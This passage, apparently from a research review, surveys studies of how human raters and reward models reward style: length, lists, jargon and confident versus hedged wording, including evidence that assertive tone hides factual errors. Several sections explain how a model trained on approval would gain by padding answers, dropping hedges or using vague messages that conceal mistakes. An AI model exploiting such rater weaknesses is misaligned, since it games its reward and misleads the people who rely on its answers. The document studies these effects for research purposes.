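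Sharma and colleagues also tested crowd workers on 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with it and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The workers, who had no internet access, compared these replies with ones that corrected the misconception and explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

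The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive falsehoods above bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the falsehoods, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehoods still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the falsehoods' advantage therefore came from their detail.

### Finding features without choosing them first

Researchers who pick features in advance can miss the ones that matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found features automatically in seven datasets. They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers representing their meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe each difference using a few features from a set of 32. GPT-5 described each feature in plain language from examples, and a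 regression estimated how the feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred to another of equal length.

Several of the features concern how committed an answer sounds:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| hh-rlhf | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit (comments ranked by upvotes) | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
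| Community Alignment (value-laden requests) | Answer depends on individual circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM (contentious topics such as abortion) | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

In three of the datasets, raters preferred answers that took a clear position, but in PRISM they rated firm opinions lower. A reader may want a direct answer about a recipe and a balanced one about abortion, so a general preference for confidence doesn't describe all raters.

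The two largest penalties are also hard to interpret. The hh-rlhf feature combines honest uncertainty with dodging the question, and a rater who marks down a dodge isn't making a mistake. On the Arena, the feature with the largest effect was refusing a request (−31 points), and voters often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal, so part of the penalty for cautious framing there may reflect a dislike of refusals. Still, Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on hh-rlhf may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

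In this study, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on the Arena by 19 points, even after allowing for length. That effect seems surprisingly large compared with the LMSYS coefficients, which imply that adding one unit of all three would raise an answer's chance of winning an even match from 50% to only about 52%.

The two regressions measure formatting differently, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They also didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models formatted more, the estimated effect of formatting would partly reflect their other strengths.

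Community Alignment avoids that last problem because a single model wrote all four answers to each request. Answers in prose instead of lists still lost 48 points. The model was told to reflect different values in its answers, so they also differed in content, but this is better evidence that formatting itself mattered.

#### Raters who disagree about lists

Community Alignment also records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each rater's tastes separately. Raters disagreed more about lists versus paragraphs than about any other feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and the preference varied with age, gender and education.

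One rater explained a choice by saying "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned." The list made the answer more useful to that person. A reward model that learns only the average preference would favor lists for everyone, including people who find them harder to read. The resulting answers would suit those readers poorly, but they needn't be false.

#### French voters

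Most of this evidence comes from English. The French government runs an arena for a general, mainly French-speaking public. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French, according to *compar:IA* (2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses 137,293 of the arena's French votes, covering 116 models, to study formatting, length and variety of vocabulary.

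In 19% of these votes users had picked the two models themselves, and in another 8% the site had deliberately matched a large model against a small one. Large and small models probably differ in both style and accuracy, so simply counting the traits that winners shared would not separate the effects of the two. The analysis also leaves out ties, as earlier work on style control did, so it covers only comparisons in which the voter preferred one answer. Some people who voted for a tie may have noticed a difference in style and decided that it didn't matter.

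### What regressions on votes leave open

None of these studies assigned style at random, so a feature may correlate with winning without causing it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Holding the model fixed doesn't solve this, because the same model may give more steps on one question than on another. Arena acknowledges the same problem with emotional tone, since positive answers may also be better.

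Suppose that in every even match one answer is right and the other wrong, and the longer answer is right 60% of the time. Voters ignore length and pick the right answer 75% of the time. The longer answer then wins 55% of the votes, the same figure that the Arena's length coefficient implies. From the votes alone, we couldn't tell these voters from people who like long answers.

Adjusting for length could make the ranking worse. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more correct information, style control takes away some of the credit the model deserves. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th under style control, so its style was associated with winning votes, but voters may still have been right to prefer its answers.

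Votes without an answer key also can't show whether raters reward style itself or miss errors because of it, since nobody can tell which winning answers were wrong. Movva and colleagues removed the questions that would have allowed this check because they wanted to study matters of taste. Chatbot Arena's voters choose their own questions, which often have no single correct answer.

These limits matter less for predicting what a reward model will learn. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can pick up a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. In the example with careful voters, a reward model that couldn't check facts would still score the longer answer about 0.2 higher, because length predicts winning. With the drift penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), a policy that started out writing long and short versions equally often would, at the optimum, write the long one about 88%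 of the time. It could lengthen its answers by padding them, which wouldn't make them more likely to be right.

The cause matters again when developers collect new votes on the trained model. The careful voters would give padded answers no extra credit, so the reward model's scores would rise while approval stayed flat, and the developers could see that something had gone wrong. Voters who liked length for its own sake would approve of the padding too, and their votes would make the model look improved.

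## Experiments that vary how confident an answer sounds

Experimenters can overcome the limits of vote data by setting an answer's tone themselves and then checking its facts. Their results help show whether raters reward an assertive tone for its own sake, miss errors because of it, or both.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests included a hidden instruction about tone or complexity. One called for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another for a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, as if it didn't. Two more called for simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 answers in total, including a baseline with no such instruction.

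Three groups of crowdworkers read the answers without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another checked each answer for seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Separate groups were necessary because when the same people scored quality and checked for errors, their quality scores correlated more strongly with the errors.

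A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes. The three researchers therefore checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. For factual errors, their results differed sharply from the crowdworkers':

| Tone | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% | 5 points |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
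| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |

The assertive answers contained the most factual errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. If the checked answers were typical, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the faulty assertive answers, 21% of the faulty baseline answers and 57% of the faulty cautious answers. These upper limits assume that every mark was correct.

The instructions asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

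The assertive tone also seemed to hide repetition, which anyone can see on the page, so lack of time or knowledge doesn't explain everything the crowdworkers missed. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while crowdworkers marked it in 1.2%. For baseline answers, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a reason. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can still be true. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. An assertive tone could improve that impression.

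#### How far the result goes

This is good evidence for error masking, but some of the effect could be a style bonus. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in more of the cautious answers than the baseline ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms. If doubt in an answer makes people suspicious of everything it says, then true answers also benefit from sounding confident. The overall error rates can't settle this because they don't show whether the crowdworkers and the researchers marked the same answers.

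The researchers did the expert ratings themselves while testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that the ratings weren't strictly unbiased. If they split the 300 answers evenly among the five kinds of instruction, they checked about 60 for each. The 24.6% and 20.3% in the table would then be about 14 and 12 answers, so chance could easily explain why assertive answers seemed to contain more errors than baseline ones.

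The cautious instruction changed more than tone. It also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, though including them didn't change the conclusions much. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. All five models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the raters' habits may have changed less.

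### Changing only the tone words

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed only the words that express certainty, which kept the versions nearly the same length (they differed by 1.5 tokens on average). Each participant saw an image of an everyday scene, a short description and a chain of reasoning that led an AI to call the behaviour morally acceptable or unacceptable. The hedged version of the reasoning used words such as "might" and "seems", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt".

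Most of the reasoning chains contained a planted mistake, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of the 800 participants saw one chain and said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
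| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported errors ten percentage points less often when the wording was confident than when it was hedged, while their agreement and trust barely changed. Taken at face value, this means that confident wording made errors harder to notice.

The effect was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest mistakes to notice. Across all tones, people caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confident wording therefore seems most likely to hide the kind of mistake these models make most often.

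The averages for each tone appear to include flawless chains, because they centre on about 46%, whereas participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed chains. Part of the ten-point drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, but probably not most of it, because participants reported errors in only 15.5% of the flawless chains. If a quarter of the chains were flawless, false alarms would have to fall from about 25% to 5% to account for half of the drop.

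Some participants also seem to have reported an error just because they disagreed with the verdict. Participants reported errors in 27% of flawless chains whose verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, but in only 4% of those whose verdict matched it. Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so this study can't measure a false positive rate the way a test with known facts can.

#### Whether a missed error turns into approval

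Masking an error helps an advocate only if a judge who misses the error then approves the answer. Among participants who saw a flawed chain, those who missed the mistake gave an average agreement score of 4.08, compared with 3.30 for those who reported one. The flat agreement scores therefore don't rule out this effect.

If missing the mistake caused the whole 0.78-point difference, then ten more participants per hundred missing it would raise average agreement by only about 0.08. The averages in the table have a margin of error of about 0.2, so the study was too small to detect such a change. It supports the claim that confident wording makes mistakes harder to notice, but it doesn't show how much approval an advocate would gain by using such wording.

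### The penalty for doubt

Hosking and colleagues measured approval more directly, with quality scores. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious answers scored lowest. Rated assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers.

The correlation between assertiveness ratings and quality scores suggests that people reward a confident style, but doesn't establish it. People may find an answer more assertive because it is good, and the rating question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, which invites them to consider its content. The quality scores also don't separate true answers from false ones.

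Factual accuracy seemed to affect quality scores only weakly. In a first set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. But the regression relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors, and crowdworkers missed most factual errors in the later experiment. The weak effect may therefore partly reflect errors that people didn't notice, rather than errors they didn't care about.

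Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other four models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, since the models also differed in other ways.

#### Certainty earns little, and doubt loses

Raters might prefer assertive answers to cautious ones because they like certainty or because they dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both effects by counting hedges and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", in four preference datasets.

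| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and explicit claims of certainty were both rarer in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. When Zhou and colleagues compared answers within pairs, raters slightly preferred plain statements to explicit claims of certainty, and preferred either of these to hedges. As in the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways.

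The penalty for hedging is small. These figures imply that when only one answer in a pair contains a hedge, that answer wins at most about 47% of the time. But training can enlarge the effect. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score hedged answers about 0.12 lower than unhedged ones. With the drift penalty used in earlier examples (β = 0.1), a model that started out hedging half its answers would hedge about 24% of them at the optimum.

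Zhou and colleagues also asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries, with help from a fictional assistant. Participants saw only the opening of the assistant's reply, such as "I think it's…", so tone was the only information they had when choosing whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

Participants relied on about 90% of replies that opened with an expression of certainty and about 90% of plain ones. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They never saw the answers, so overlooked mistakes can't explain these choices. Participants preferred replies without a hedge because of their style, and expressing certainty didn't strengthen that preference. An advocate facing such a judge could do as well by leaving out its doubts as by claiming certainty.

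Looking something up is a sensible response to an uncertain reply. The speaker may have intended it, and it doesn't necessarily mean the listener disapproves of the reply. But a rater comparing two answers usually has to pick one, so the same caution counts against the answer that admitted doubt.

### When hedges help people reject wrong answers

Under the confidence heuristic, listeners have reason to prefer unhedged answers as long as speakers hedge when they are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested how well people use hedges when speakers do this. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, who was right half the time. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero if they looked the answer up. They learned how they had done after each round.

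When Marvin expressed certainty only about correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. They could check the answers only by looking them up, so this again shows the effect of tone rather than a failure to notice errors.

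Those five answers had a lasting effect. Marvin's wording matched the truth in the remaining 30 rounds, but participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, for whom Marvin had hedged five correct answers instead, recovered to 98%. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

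#### Hedges on random answers

Hedges can help even when they carry no information about which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could consult other sources. In two of the groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the engine's answers, so both correct and incorrect answers had them.

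First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", made participants less confident in the engine and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain in accuracy to less reliance on the engine's wrong answers. That fits error masking, because it suggests that unhedged wording had kept some participants from noticing mistakes they were able to find. The general drop in agreement also fits a style bonus for unhedged answers.

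The gain may depend on how often the engine was wrong. Suppose people who search for themselves instead of accepting the engine's answer get 70% of questions right. A randomly placed hedge that makes them search then raises their chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points if the engine is right half the time, but lowers it by 20 points if the engine is right 90% of the time.

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…", had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. If that difference is real, an advocate that has to express doubt could lose less approval by doing so impersonally.

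#### Hedges on wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined what happens when someone who knows the correct answer decides where to hedge. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses one to place. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the model can see the available pieces. In the recordings the researchers selected, the model chose the right piece about 36% of the time.

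The researchers asked 210 people to judge these moves from the person's position. Each participant saw one version of the messages or the board:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points |
| The same description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points |
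| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 often just repeated the person's vague description, which gave participants nothing to check. Adding a precise description made wrong moves easier to spot without making participants accept fewer correct ones. Participants found the model equally confident with and without the precise description, so the original messages hid errors because of what they left out rather than because of their tone.

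Adding the hedges helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that Poelitz and colleagues chose to hedge fell from 59% to 34%. Participants did about as well as those who could see the board. Acceptance of correct moves, none of which were hedged, fell by about five points, which wasn't statistically significant.

The hedges may not have caused the whole drop. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves also fell, from 51% to 37%. Seeing a partner express doubt about some moves may have made people more careful about the others, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

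### Who decides where the hedges go

The same hedges worked much less well when Poelitz and colleagues placed them according to the model's own uncertainty. They asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (about 69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves.

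Acceptance of the wrong moves with these hedges fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the correct moves with hedges fell from 87% to 49%, but this figure rests on just 13 moves and the researchers treat it as descriptive. People seem to have reacted to the expression of doubt itself, whether or not the move was right, which this report calls a style bonus for unhedged moves. The hedges that used the answer key looked more like a fix for error masking only because the researchers had kept them off the correct moves.

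Models can judge their own answers better than this. Over the full set of recorded moves, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities separated right choices from wrong ones better than chance, although they didn't on the moves in the human study. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their confidence when answering multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were right in 53% of the answers that expressed certainty and 32% of those that contained a hedge. Hedges from such models would give a judge useful information if training didn't remove them.

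An advocate rewarded for approval has little reason to keep hedges in its messages. The puzzle study wasn't a training experiment, but its acceptance rates show which messages would have earned the most approval. In the study, 36% of moves were correct. Participants accepted about 50% of all moves when the messages contained precise descriptions and well-placed hedges, about 65% without the hedges, and about 79% with the original vague messages, which left them unable to tell right moves from wrong ones.

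## Experiments that vary length, formatting and technical language

Replacing "probably" with "definitely" changes an answer's tone and almost nothing else. Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. Experimenters have tried reversing which of two answers is longer, attaching longer and shorter explanations to the same answer, and rewriting answers to add padding, lists or jargon. People like some of these changes and dislike others, and reward models' scores don't always match human preferences.

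### Lawyers and the longer draft

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience to compare pieces of legal work written by a language model. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and resembled work at large law firms, such as drafting questions for a first client interview.

This kind of work has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues created differences in quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. The lawyers preferred the draft written to the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

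The higher-level draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons, and a typical excellent draft was twice as long as the intermediate one. To separate level from length, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent draft and had the model write a new draft at the same lower level as before, but longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old draft had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the target for the new intermediate draft would be 3,000.

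Twelve of the lawyers came back and judged 300 pairs that they had judged before, now with the longer competitor:

| Excellent draft compared with | Comparisons | Excellent draft preferred when longer | Excellent draft preferred when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate draft | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good draft | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 41.

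#### Where the 66% comes from

Yang and colleagues split the excellent drafts' advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- when the excellent draft is longer, its win rate is 0.5 + Q + L
- when it is shorter, its win rate is 0.5 + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Under the model, the excellent draft would have won 57% of the time if both drafts had been equally long. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

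The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes. But a model with more room to write may add useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the extra material improved the substance of the new competitors, and this accounted for 10 points of the drop, L would be 8.3 points and length's share would fall to 41%.

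In legal work, a longer draft may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, so even the 66% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the lawyers' preference was a mistake.

Other results suggest that the lawyers weren't choosing on length alone. If they had always picked the longer draft, they would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time in the original comparisons, instead of 67% of the time. The size of the difference in length also mattered little. They preferred the higher-level draft in 64% of pairs with the smallest differences (up to 337 words) and 66% of pairs with the largest (962 words or more).

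However, they may have had little else to judge by. Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score drafts against detailed checklists written by legal experts. The higher-level draft beat the lower one only 54% of the time on these scores, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual items were ties. Yang and colleagues suggest that the checklists may miss qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but can't easily list. Another possibility is that the drafts differed only slightly in substance.

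The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. But each draft appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons on a task, so the lawyer didn't need to read it afresh each time. Yang and colleagues note that the speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

The reversal is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, affects experts' verdicts. It can't show whether length makes experts judge a false answer more favorably, because none of the drafts was known to be wrong.

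### Longer explanations for the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers. They kept the model's answer the same and varied the explanation that came with it. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Each length came in three levels of stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

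The 179 participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates rose with each increase in the explanation's length, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data are mild evidence that there is no real difference between the two. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 or higher, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

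The longer explanations raised confidence without changing this score much, so right and wrong answers seem to have gained about equally, which is a style bonus rather than error masking. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting masking, because most participants knew little about the subjects and could barely spot errors even without an explanation.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and newer models may give better explanations. Still, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise finds no evidence that any of its four explanation conditions substantially changed how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. It varied the kind of explanation rather than the length.

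#### Thorough answers with mistakes in them

People with more expertise and the means to check also miss errors in thorough answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and unnecessary material in 77%. Its answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for answers by human programmers.

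Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight questions. They could search the web and run the code, and both answers had the same fonts and layout. They still failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations helped convince them.

The programmers nevertheless preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct and more concise. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% were wrong. However, ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, which Kabir and colleagues had drawn at random from the 517, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if the programmers had ignored correctness. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so chance could explain the difference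 between 77% and 63%.

The human and ChatGPT answers differed in content as well as style, so this study can't isolate the effect of thoroughness. It does show that a wrong answer can look complete enough that someone able to test it accepts it. The error rates for ChatGPT are out of date, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022.

### Rewriting an answer and then rewriting it back

To vary length alone, an experimenter could ask a language model to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then compare the result with the original. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that the model may make other changes too. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6, an increase that could be wrongly attributed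 to the new first letter.

The solution is to rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o changed the first rewrite so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Because GPT-4o tidied up both rewrites, comparing them correctly shows that the opening letter doesn't affect the score.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under test. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption well, but rewrites that change length may not, because padding a text and trimming it are different skills. If GPT-4o pads clumsily and trims neatly, a reader could prefer the trimmed version for its better prose.

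Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison.

#### People and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. It studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Hosking and colleagues had also asked models to use complex language, but the models wrote new answers, so the content could change along with the language.

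For each feature, GPT-4o wrote a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were crowdworkers, but three members of the research team judged the vagueness pairs, which needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models scored the same answers.

| Feature | People preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
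|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the verdicts. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so people slightly disfavored these features while the models clearly favored them.

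Noise could explain some of the difference in strength. The agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 42% of the structure pairs. Inconsistent verdicts pull a correlation towards zero, whereas a reward model gives the same score every time. But noise alone wouldn't turn a general liking for these features into a slight dislike.

The result for length is closer to that of Reber and colleagues than it first appears. The reward models picked the longer version 60% of the time, which is a mild preference, since they would have picked it about half the time if they had ignored length. Their preferences differ widely from people's mainly because people disliked the padding.

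The models' choices about jargon matched people's poorly, even though the models showed little preference on average, picking the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time. They disagreed with people on more than 50% of pairs, compared with about 49% if their choices had been unrelated to people's. The models apparently could not predict which technical terms people would accept.

Language models used directly as judges had similar problems. About 75–85% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released by early 2025, preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, while people were evenly split.

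### Why people can like length and dislike padding

The lawyers moved towards longer drafts and the crowdworkers away from longer answers, but both results can be right because "longer" meant different things in the two experiments.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the long legal drafts from scratch, so it could use the extra space for further arguments or examples. GPT-4o was told to lengthen an existing answer and change nothing else. In an illustration from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a statement that exercise "improves cardiovascular health" becomes one about "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". A sensible reader could prefer the longer legal draft and the shorter advice about exercise. Ordinary preference data, including the Arena votes behind style control, mixes answers that are longer because they say more with answers that are longer only because they use more words.

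The two groups also read under different conditions. The crowdworkers compared answers of different lengths to single-sentence questions, and were paid on the assumption that each pair would take about four minutes. They had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully. The lawyers spent about half as long on documents that could differ by more than a thousand words. Padding is easy to notice in a short answer, but a hurried reader of a long document may have to take length as a sign of thoroughness.

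These experiments neither support nor refute the natural expectation that experts are less swayed by length than crowdworkers, because the two groups never judged the same material. A direct test would give lawyers padded drafts and vary how long they had to read them.

The average of −0.12 also combines a strong preference for structured answers, which most raters in the Community Alignment data shared, with a strong dislike of jargon. A simple bias towards polished answers would therefore describe how people respond to lists, but not how they respond to technical language.

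### Whether the rater or the imitation is at fault

In Wen and colleagues' terms, the reward models' bias toward padding and jargon is part of the gap between R^train, the score used in training, and R^human, the approval of human raters. A model trained on these scores could gain by padding its answers, but people who read them would tend to mark them down. People and reward models both give higher scores to structured answers, however, so fresh human labels would reinforce the use of lists rather than correct it.

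Preferring lists isn't necessarily an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't separate true answers from false ones, so their results can't show whether a list makes a mistake harder to spot.

The reward models probably learned these preferences from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from that data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices and conclude that reward models magnify slight patterns in human preferences.

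But people made few of those choices. The data came from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled from existing datasets, and they list who labelled each part:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Almost half of the human-labelled pairs also come from a safety dataset in which, by rule, a refusal won if the request was harmful and lost if it was harmless. So only about 9% of the whole collection reflects people rating how helpful an answer was. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a revised version, so the exact shares may differ.

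The 65.5% figure therefore mostly describes ArmoRM. The newer reward models may have learned to favour lists and jargon from an older model, rather than by exaggerating a human preference. Subject matter may also contribute, since about half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are maths problems, where an answer set out in steps may simply be better.

A reward model can also learn to favour length from raters who made no mistake, as with the careful voters in the earlier example. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the rule "prefer the longer draft" predicts their choices about 67% of the time, almost exactly as well as the intended quality levels do. A reward model trained only on those labels therefore wouldn't learn to tell quality from length.

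### Teaching a reward model to dislike padding

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and kept it as the preferred one. Training on these pairs gives the reward model repeated examples of padding or jargon in the rejected answer.

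Between 500 and 1,000 of these examples per feature had a large effect. When Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for the longer version fell from 60% to 45%, and their preference for jargon fell from 48% to about 23%, close to the 21% for humans. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9% on average.

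A model can match people's overall rate and still disagree with them about particular answers. In the versions that targeted one feature at a time, disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3 points, with a confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The models' preference for long answers had weakened, but there is no clear evidence that they had learned which long answers people dislike.

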